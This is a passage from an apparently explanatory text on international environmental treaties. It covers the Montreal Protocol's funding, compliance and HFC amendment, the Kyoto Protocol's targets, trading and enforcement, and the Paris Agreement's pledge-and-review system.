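Developing countries got most of the money they asked for. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which must meet "all agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developed countries pay into it according to the UN scale of assessments, and an executive committee with balanced membership from developed and developing countries oversees the spending. Donors promised $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The American government, which had at first opposed new money, secured a clause under which the fund would set no precedent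 for arrangements on other environmental problems.

Developing countries got much less on technology. Parties must take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes under "fair and most favourable conditions", but no company has to sell a patent or license it cheaply.

India's demand for conditional obligations produced a compromise. The amended Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" effective financial help and technology transfer. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the parties must take up the matter at their next meeting. Until then, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it. The parties decide what happens next, so the country is not automatically released from its obligations.

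China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The ten-year delay ran from the London schedule, so they had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, even after developed countries had moved their own deadline to 1996. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. China stopped ordinary production in 2007 and India in 2008.

The fund still matters, but donors now give less than its experts advise. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The secretariat calls the package adequate, but even including unspent money carried over, it is little more than half of the lower estimate.

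### Reports, panels and the Russian case

Each party must report its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance within nine months of the end of the year. It must list separately the amounts destroyed and the amounts used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because these do not count towards its limits. The parties later agreed that each must also license its imports and exports, which lets people compare one country's figures with another's.

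Three standing panels advise on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its cost. The technology panel has been especially useful for tightening limits because its members include engineers from the industries concerned, who can tell delegates which uses of a chemical already have a workable substitute. A government that opposes an earlier date has to argue with those engineers as well as with other diplomats.

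If a party exceeds a limit, the secretariat, another party or the party itself can bring the case to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and sends recommendations to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the protocol.

Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995, with its economy in collapse, it told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by January 1996 and asked for more time. Belarus and Ukraine had similar trouble. Because Russia counted as a developed country, it had no grace period and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The committee treated the request as an admission of future non-compliance. In December 1995 the parties offered to make Russia eligible for international aid if it submitted detailed data and a phase-out plan and did not export the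 chemicals to most countries outside the former Soviet Union. Russia objected to the export limits, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway.

The money came mainly through the Global Environment Facility, a fund that could support former communist countries. Russia still missed the deadline by almost five years, and in the meantime smugglers sold large quantities of CFCs in the West, some of them Russian. In 1998 ten donor governments agreed, through the World Bank, to help pay to close Russia's seven production plants, and production ended in December 2000.

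The procedure worked in Russia's case partly because Russia admitted the problem and needed the aid, which donors could withhold if the plants stayed open. The committee could do much less about a breach that did not appear in any government's figures.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster as less of the gas remained in old foam and refrigerators to leak out. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at the American agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

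Their measurements from remote stations placed the source in eastern Asia but could not identify the country. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

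Air monitoring therefore exposed a breach that the treaty's official reports had missed. But scientists published the evidence about five years after the increase in emissions began, and data from some stations accounted for only about half of it. The other stations were too far from the likely sources to show whether the rest came from elsewhere in China, from India or from somewhere else. Scientists also could not measure production directly. Foam holds most of its CFC-11 for years, so the factories must have made considerably more than scientists detected in the air.

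The parties never put China through the non-compliance procedure, because its reported figures were within the limits. In 2019 they adopted a general decision that encouraged all parties to look for illegal production and report the causes of significant cases.

The parties now face a similar gap with HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that some factories release as a by-product. Air measurements imply larger emissions than governments report, and such discrepancies were among the most contentious items at the 2025 annual meeting, according to the research institute IISD. In November 2026 the parties encouraged the voluntary sharing of observations and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News'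 *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Extending the protocol to HFCs

The protocol had helped to create the problem of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them under the protocol. Opponents answered that greenhouse gases belonged to the climate treaties, and the talks took seven years. By 2016 the world's HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

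The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. They justified using an ozone treaty by pointing to the Vienna Convention's general duty to prevent harm from changes to the ozone layer, including effects on climate. The main limits, as summarised in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reduce HFCs without ending their use:

| Parties | Limits start | Final cut from baseline |
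|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

India again won extra time, along with other countries where people depend heavily on air conditioning. The Multilateral Fund covers the new obligations, and the amendment extends the trade ban to HFCs from 2033.

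The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. By November 2025, 169 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). A year later the total was 176 of 198, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 still outside include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Qatar. The secretariat had urged countries to aim for universal ratification by October 2026. They missed that goal, but the largest producers and consumers have joined.

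So far, almost all parties bound by the first limits have met them, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Experts had projected that without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions would nearly triple between 2020 and 2050. The secretariat expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The Kigali Amendment shows that the parties could extend the protocol beyond ozone depletion, but the new problem was similar to the old one. HFCs came from the same industry and went into the same equipment, and the largest Western producers had newer refrigerants to sell. The protocol still does not limit nitrous oxide, even though each year's human emissions of it now do more damage to the ozone layer than those of any other gas. Most of those emissions come from fertilised soils and manure, and a treaty designed around a few chemical producers cannot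 easily regulate millions of farms.

### The state of the ozone layer

The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers controlled uses, but factories may still make some of the same chemicals as feedstock. These feedstock chemicals leak in larger amounts than scientists expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

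The atmosphere recovers much more slowly than industry changes. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

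The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and finds that the long-term recovery is still on track.

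## From the climate convention to Kyoto: binding targets for some states

Climate negotiators followed the model of the ozone treaties. They first agreed on a convention with general duties, in 1992, and then on the Kyoto Protocol, in 1997, which set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 industrialised countries and the European Community. The United States, which produced over a third of that group's carbon dioxide, never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew just before the first limits expired. The other 36 countries met their targets, but researchers still disagree about how much the protocol reduced their emissions.

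### The convention's aim for 2000

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published advice on what a climate treaty might contain. *Legal and Institutional Mechanisms*, by Rochon, Attard and Beetham, said the convention should generally follow the format of the Vienna Convention, with separate annexes or protocols for specific obligations. It left open whether the convention itself should limit carbon dioxide.

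The European Community wanted the climate convention to set a binding emissions target. *Council Decision 94/69/EC* (European Communities, 1994) restates the Community's goal of holding its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to the 1990 level. The American government refused to accept a binding target, and the negotiators settled on wording that both could sign. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992).

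The compromise is in Article 4.2, which splits the target between two paragraphs. The first recognises that returning to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help, but does not specify the level. The second requires developed countries to report details of their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels, but sets no date. An earlier United Nations draft used the weaker word "guideline" instead of "aim". American emissions in 2000 were about 14 per cent above 1990 levels, but no other government could show that the United States had broken the treaty.

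Even so, the text was more specific than the Vienna Convention's "appropriate measures". It gave governments a number to compare with their results, and it required the COP to review at its first session whether the commitments were adequate. The ozone negotiators had relied on a non-binding resolution, rather than a treaty duty like this one, to restart their talks.

### The Berlin Mandate

The first COP met in Berlin in March and April 1995 and concluded that the commitments were "not adequate". Its decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on "a protocol or another legal instrument" that would set numerical limits for developed countries after 2000. Under the mandate, the parties were to finish by their third session, in 1997, and the talks would "not introduce any new commitments" for developing countries.

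The exemption had a basis in the preamble of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, which notes that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions and that emissions per person in developing countries were still low. But the exemption went further than the ozone rules, which gave developing countries ten extra years and then required cuts. The Berlin Mandate set no date for developing countries to begin cuts.

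Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, drafted an article that would have let a developing country volunteer for a target with its own starting year and level. The small island states had originally proposed something similar. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history of the negotiations that Estrada reviewed before publication, follows the article through the final weeks. The main bloc of developing countries demanded that it be deleted, apparently because they suspected that a voluntary target would soon become an expected one. European governments then proposed extra conditions, including a vote on each volunteer's offer. Estrada told them that this was the best way to "kill" the article, and it was left out of the final protocol.

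### How a Kyoto target worked

Each target is a percentage of a country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* lists 92 per cent for the European Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and Canada, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland. Together the targets were meant to bring these countries' combined emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The Community's fifteen members divided their joint target so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 per cent while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 per cent.

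The target applied to total emissions over the five years from 2008 to 2012, so a cold winter or a boom in one year would not put a country in breach. In simplified form, a country complied if:

$$\sum_{t=2008}^{2012} E_t \;\le\; 5\,p\,E_{0} + B - S + F$$

Here *E₀* is base-year emissions and *p* is the percentage in the protocol. *B* and *S* are the one-tonne units that the country bought and sold, and *F* is its net credit for forests and land.

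The targets covered the combined emissions of six gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, HFCs, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride. The parties weighted each gas by how much a tonne warms the climate over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane counted as 21 and nitrous oxide as 310. A hypothetical country that emitted 85.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.4 million of methane and 0.02 million of nitrous oxide in 1990 therefore had base-year emissions of 85.4 + 8.4 + 6.2 = 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. With a target of 92 per cent, it could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. It could cut whichever gas was cheapest to reduce, which gave it more choice than the ozone protocol's separate groups of chemicals did.

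A country could also meet its target by paying for reductions elsewhere. It could buy unused allowances from another country with a target, or earn credits by funding a project there (joint implementation). Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), it could earn credits from projects in developing countries. The CDM began as a Brazilian proposal for a fund financed by penalties on countries that missed their targets, but negotiators turned it into a market that countries could use to meet their targets.

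Emissions trading had little precedent. The UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 review of existing treaties found few that used market methods, although the Montreal Protocol let parties transfer production quotas. The United States had proposed trading and wanted it in return for accepting binding limits. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) quotes one participant who described the American case as "a flexibility argument intertwined with a costs argument". Most European negotiators were sceptical and wanted countries to make most of their cuts at home. Many developing countries opposed trading outright, and the dispute nearly ended the conference. At about 3.30 on the last morning, some fifty delegates spoke on trading, and Estrada warned that it "could blow up the whole protocol". He saved the protocol by moving trading to its own article and leaving the rules for later.

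Those rules mattered a great deal because of countries like Russia. Suppose a second invented country also emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 100 per cent, but its heavy industry has since collapsed. It is allowed to emit 500 million tonnes over the five years but emits only 325 million, leaving it with 175 million spare units. The first country emits 490 million tonnes, 30 million over its limit, and buys 30 million of those units. Both countries now comply, although neither has done anything to reduce emissions. Critics called such spare units "hot air".

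### The Senate's conditions

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed any agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

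The resolution was not law, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate was demanding something that the American government had agreed to rule out two years earlier in the Berlin Mandate. President Clinton tried to reconcile the two positions that October by pledging to accept binding obligations only if "key developing nations meaningfully participate", as quoted in a later resolution of the Illinois General Assembly. The Kyoto Protocol did not secure that participation. The United States signed it in November 1998, but the administration would not send it to the Senate until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. In March 2001 the new president, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol, objecting that it exempted China and India and would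 damage the economy.

It is hard to know whether the Senate would have approved a protocol that covered China. Senators who cared mainly about cost could vote for the resolution alongside those who cared about fairness, and American emissions were already well above the target of 93 per cent. But the exemption gave both groups an easily defended objection. The resolution cited a forecast that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015, and China alone passed the United States in about 2006.

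### Why Russia became decisive

To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least 55 states, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The first threshold was easy to reach because developing countries could provide most of the ratifications without taking on emissions targets. The second depended on a few large emitters.

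Negotiators had considered several figures for the second number, and Estrada insisted on telling ministers that one of the higher ones would let a single country block the treaty. According to the official table of emissions, the United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, Russia for 17.4, Japan for 8.5, Canada for 3.3 and Australia for 2.1. The choice of threshold therefore decided whether the protocol could survive an American refusal:

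| Threshold | Who supported it | Largest share that could stay out | Room left without the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Japan and Canada, early in the conference | 25% | None: the US alone could block |
| 65% | Canada, on the last night | 35% | None: the US alone could block |
| 60% | Japan, on the last night | 40% | 3.9 points |
| 55% | Estrada's final text | 45% | 8.9 points |

Without the United States, the remaining countries had 63.9 per cent. Russia therefore had a veto, because without it the others would have had 46.5 per cent, too little for the protocol to enter into force. The European Union and Russia together had only 41.6 per cent, so the other countries could have brought the protocol into force without them. This contradicts Depledge's claim that any two of the three largest emitters could have blocked it.

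Japan was just short of a veto, since the others would have had 55.4 per cent without it, but they would have had only 53.3 per cent if Australia had stayed out as well. This gave several governments a strong bargaining position when the parties met in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001 to finish the rules. Japan won forest credits of up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, worth almost four of the six percentage points in its target. Russia got its forest allowance raised from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes. Thompson finds that uncertainty about the costs and effects of climate policy explains much of the flexibility in the 1997 text, but that these later additions owed more to self-interest and bargaining power.

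Japan ratified in June 2002, and Australia announced that it would not. Without the United States, Australia and Russia, the remaining countries accounted for 44.4 per cent of the emissions that counted towards entry into force. The threshold was 55 per cent, so the protocol now needed Russia to ratify. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they were already about a third below that, so it did not have to cut anything. It could expect to sell its spare emission units, although the largest likely buyer, the United States, had withdrawn. President Putin delayed until May 2004, when the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and he said openly that this would help. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, compared with less than sixteen months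 for the Montreal Protocol.

### The penalty and Canada's withdrawal

During the negotiations, the United States had suggested that a country could "borrow" emissions from a later period and repay them with interest. Other governments disliked letting countries overshoot, but repayment with interest later became the penalty for missing a target. Under rules that the parties agreed at Marrakesh and formally adopted in 2005, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell units in the meantime.

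This was stricter on paper than anything in the ozone treaties, but easy to escape. A country that overshot by 20 million tonnes would owe 26 million in the next period. If it would otherwise have accepted a limit of 430 million, it could hold out for 456 million and use the extra 26 million to cover the penalty. Nobody could force a lower figure on it, because the protocol required each country's written consent to its own target. The country could also refuse a target for the next period, or leave. The ban on selling units meant little to a country that had none to sell.

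The penalty's legal force was doubtful too. Article 18 requires an amendment for any procedure with "binding consequences", but the parties adopted this one by a decision. Saudi Arabia proposed such an amendment, which the UNFCCC lists on the agenda for the first meeting of the protocol's parties, but it never entered into force.

Canada's target was 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2010 it was emitting about 17 per cent more than in 1990. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that compliance would have meant spending about C$14 billion, largely on foreign credits. His estimate was probably too high. Countries had until late 2015 to complete their purchases, and by the end of 2012 some credits cost less than one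 euro each. Canada was short of about 700 million credits, although buying that many would have pushed up the price. Canada faced no legal consequence for leaving, and the protocol, unlike the Montreal Protocol, did not restrict trade with countries outside it.

### The second period

The protocol required its parties to start considering new targets at least seven years before the first ones expired. They did so in 2005, in the first decision in the UNFCCC's proceedings of that year's meeting. They agreed on new targets in Doha in December 2012, three weeks before the first ones expired. The Doha Amendment set targets for 2013 to 2020 averaging 18 per cent below 1990 levels, but only for the EU and 37 countries, which together produced roughly 15 per cent of the world's emissions. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but declined new targets.

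The amendment could enter into force only after three-quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 of 192, had ratified it. Most parties were developing countries that had no targets and little reason to hurry. Even the EU did not ratify it until December 2017. The last ratification needed came in October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the final day of the period it governed. In the meantime, the countries with targets had mostly applied them voluntarily, and governments had turned to the self-set pledges of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

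The amendment did contain a modest version of the ozone protocol's adjustment procedure. A country could use it to tighten only its own target, and the change would bind that country without fresh ratification unless more than three-quarters of the parties voting objected.

### Compliance and its causes

In 2016, Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen published the most complete study of compliance, using final emission inventories and records of unit transfers. Of the 36 countries that took part throughout the first period, 27 kept their own emissions within their targets. The other nine, including Japan, Spain, Austria and Norway, emitted more than their allowance but bought enough units to comply. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than the protocol allowed.

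Most of that margin had little to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes a year to "hot air" from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, most of which happened before countries negotiated targets. They calculate that if the United States and Canada had stayed in the protocol with the same emissions, the margin would have shrunk by only about 1 billion tonnes. The group would therefore still have met its total without further cuts.

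Japan met its target of 6 per cent below the base year only by counting both forest credits and foreign units. Its actual emissions averaged 1.4 per cent above the base year. Forest credits lowered the official figure by 3.9 points and foreign units by another 5.9, so Japan reported a reduction of 8.4 per cent. Many of the foreign units did not represent real reductions. In 2015 the Stockholm Environment Institute examined a sample of 60 joint implementation projects and concluded that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Most of these credits came from Russia and Ukraine. The institute estimated that their use may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

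The CDM had similar trouble with HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product that still worries the ozone treaty's parties. Destroying it cost so little and earned so many credits that a factory could profit from making more of it to destroy. As early as 2005, Kyoto's parties discussed the risk that companies would build new plants for this purpose.

The recession that began in 2008 also helped the EU meet its target. In 2007 the emissions of the fifteen pre-2004 members were about 5 per cent below their base-year level, short of the 8 per cent they had promised. Over the next five years, emissions averaged about 12 per cent below that level. Factories closed and freight traffic fell, but renewable energy also grew, so the recession does not explain the whole drop.

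To isolate the protocol's effect, economists have compared countries that had targets with countries that did not. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Because greener countries may be more likely to ratify, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification, assuming that membership reflects a willingness to join treaties and does not itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 per cent but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods and exclude those from making exports. The domestic cuts seem to have been offset by leakage, the move of production to countries without limits.

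Two other studies reached similar figures for domestic emissions. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) matched similar countries in a panel of 170 covering 1992 to 2009, and found that those with targets emitted about 7 per cent less carbon dioxide than those without. Nada Maamoun (2019) estimated what the ratifying countries would have emitted without Kyoto and also found a reduction of about 7 per cent. However, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) applied a related method to major emitters one at a time and found very little evidence of any effect.

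The first two studies rely mostly on years before the recession, so the slump cannot explain their results. But this also means that they mainly measure what countries did before 2008 to prepare for their targets. The targets probably reduced domestic emissions by a few per cent. Whether they reduced global emissions is much less certain, because the carbon footprint result comes from a period when Chinese exports were growing rapidly for many other reasons. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement were more than 50 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1990.

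### The case for Kyoto

Kyoto's defenders point first to full compliance. Michael Grubb, an economist who has followed the climate talks since their early years, wrote in 2016 that compliance by every remaining participant was a real legal achievement, especially after so many predictions of failure. That is fair to countries such as Japan, which spent money to comply when they could have withdrawn, as Canada did. It is less persuasive for the group as a whole, because most members met their targets without buying emissions credits, and Canada left when compliance would have been expensive.

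A compliance committee enforced Kyoto's accounting rules more successfully than anyone enforced its targets. The protocol required each country with a target to maintain a national system for estimating emissions by IPCC-approved methods, and expert teams checked the results. In 2008 the committee barred Greece from emissions trading because its system for preparing inventories was inadequate, and lifted the ban that November after Greece had improved it. A suspension mattered to governments and companies that wanted to trade, and the remedy was to hire staff and fix the data, which cost far less than closing power stations.

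Kyoto also indirectly helped to create carbon markets. The EU had resisted emissions trading in 1997, and its proposal for a carbon tax had failed because tax measures needed unanimity. Facing a binding target, it launched an emissions trading system for power stations and heavy industry in 2005. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2018) compared regulated plants in four European countries with similar unregulated ones, and found that the system cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012 without harming the companies' economic performance. The EU might have adopted a similar policy anyway, since it had set its own climate goal before Kyoto, but the protocol gave it a numerical target with a deadline. The market continued after the first targets expired.

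## The Paris Agreement: binding procedures and self-set pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to write a climate pledge, report on it and replace it every five years. Each government chooses the content of its pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and the treaty does not require it to meet its target. The agreement is a separate treaty under the same convention as the Kyoto Protocol, so it works legally as a protocol, although negotiators avoided the word in its title.

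### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments had planned to agree on a successor to Kyoto's first targets at the Copenhagen COP in December 2009. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text among themselves, the Copenhagen Accord. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected when it reached the full conference. Because the COP works by consensus, it could only "take note" of the accord, which left it with no legal standing.

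The accord did contain the idea behind the Paris Agreement, that each country would set its own target or planned actions. Countries were to enter these in an annex, and within about a year those producing some 80 per cent of global emissions had done so. They included China and India, which had refused any numerical targets under Kyoto.

In Durban in 2011 the parties opened talks on a new agreement "applicable to all Parties", which ended the exemption that the Berlin Mandate had given developing countries. Two years later in Warsaw they invited every government to submit an intended contribution before the Paris conference. The United States and China announced theirs together in November 2014. The United States pledged to cut emissions 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China pledged that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. More than 180 countries had submitted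 pledges by the time the Paris conference ended, so negotiators no longer had to bargain over each country's target.

The agreement needed ratification by 55 parties producing 55 per cent of global emissions. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption and much faster than the Kyoto Protocol did.

States joined quickly partly because the treaty required little beyond what they had already chosen. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* argues that this approach was arguably the only one politically feasible at the time, but that it will reduce compliance. The international lawyer Bodansky, in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, is less worried about the loss of binding targets, because making targets binding can also lead states to stay out or promise less.

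### What a party has to do

A treaty can be binding without every sentence in it creating a duty, as Bodansky (2016) points out, so the verbs matter. Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, places the core provisions on a scale from hard obligations to "non-obligations". The main provisions on emissions in the *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015) divide roughly as follows:

| Strength | What the provision covers | Article and verb |
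|---|---|---|
| Must do | Prepare, submit and maintain an NDC | 4.2, "shall" |
| Must do | Submit a new NDC every five years, with the information needed to understand it | 4.8 and 4.9, "shall" |
| Must do | Report emissions and progress towards the NDC | 13.7, "shall" |
| Must pursue | Domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the NDC | 4.2, "shall pursue" |
| Expected | Make each NDC stronger than the last and as ambitious as possible | 4.3, "will" |
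| Expected | Developed countries set absolute targets for their whole economies | 4.4, "should" |
| Shared aim | Hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C | 2.1, no duty on any one party |

The duties in the first three rows are specific binding obligations, since anyone can check whether a government has submitted a document. The duty to pursue measures is harder to classify. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* reports that early commentators disagreed, with Bodansky reading the sentence as stating an aim and Rajamani reading it as a binding duty of conduct. A duty of conduct obliges a state to make a proper effort, while a duty of result obliges it to succeed.

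Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year, and its existing policies would take it to 110 million by 2035. Its government pledges to stay below 120 million. It will meet that pledge without doing anything new, and a later pledge of 115 million would count as progress. A second country also emits 100 million tonnes, pledges 60 million, passes strict laws and reaches 70 million. It has cut far more than the first country but missed its target. Kyoto would have required it to buy units to cover the difference, but under Paris it has no obligation to make up the shortfall, as long as its effort was genuine.

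Article 4.3 was meant to discourage countries from weakening their pledges, and Article 4.11 allows a party to adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing" it. In 2017 some American officials argued that these articles prevented the United States from lowering its target, so it would have to leave the agreement. Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, who had been the State Department's lead climate lawyer in Paris, replied that the treaty discouraged weaker pledges but did not prohibit them.

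### "Shall" and "should" in Article 4.4

On 12 December 2015, the final afternoon of the Paris conference, the French presidency issued a text in which developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets. Earlier drafts had used "should". John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told the French that his government could not accept the stronger word. After a delay, a secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

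The United States objected because Republicans controlled the Senate and President Obama had no prospect of a two-thirds majority there. He planned to join under his own authority instead. That was easier to defend if the agreement's binding parts were procedural or repeated duties in the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. A new legal duty to have an emissions target would have undermined this argument.

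Obama accepted the agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote. Critics pointed out that in 1992 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had expected any later agreement on emission targets and timetables to come back to the Senate for consent. The administration answered that the Paris targets were not legally binding. Before the conference, Bodansky had noted in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments* that a binding agreement signals stronger commitment by a whole country when its legislature has to approve it. The United States joined without that commitment, and later presidents could also withdraw without a Senate vote.

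### The five-year cycle

In each round, governments submit pledges, the parties review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", and governments are then supposed to submit stronger pledges. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, and pledges with targets for 2035 were due by 10 February 2025. The next stocktake is due in 2028.

Only 15 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline, according to IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025), and the countries that missed it produced 83 per cent of global emissions. One of the 15 was the United States, whose new president had already announced that it would leave the agreement. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said it made sense for governments to take longer if that produced better plans.

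Most of them did submit eventually, so the duty to submit works, though slowly. By the end of September 2025, 64 parties had submitted, and by 9 November the total was 113, according to Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025). A year later it was 167, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 COP in Antalya that the parties did not adopt.

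The duty to report has a similar record. According to the same draft, countries had submitted 140 first progress reports, which were due at the end of 2024, and 112 expert reviews were complete. After its review, each country answers questions from other governments in an open session, and 80 countries had done so. The stocktake assesses only the world's collective progress, so it does not assign any country a share of the shortfall.

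A compliance committee opens a case automatically when a party fails to submit an NDC or a progress report. It can give advice, recommend a plan or publish findings of fact. But the rules the parties adopted in 2018 bar the committee from addressing the content of an NDC in these cases, and Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". A government is therefore more likely to face a case for submitting a serious pledge very late than for submitting an empty one on time.

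Attempts to make the pledges more precise have also stalled. In Antalya, the parties could not agree on guidance about what features an NDC should have. The item moved automatically to the next session's agenda, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

### Pledges, policies and projected warming

Two groups regularly project warming by 2100 from countries' pledges and policies: UNEP, in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*, and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that scores governments. Both make one estimate for policies already in place and another that assumes countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 (or, in 2015, their first pledges).

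| Estimate | Current policies | Pledges met in full |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP's figures are levels the world has a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker's are central estimates, so the rows are best compared within each group. Small changes can also come from better data or changes in method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C.

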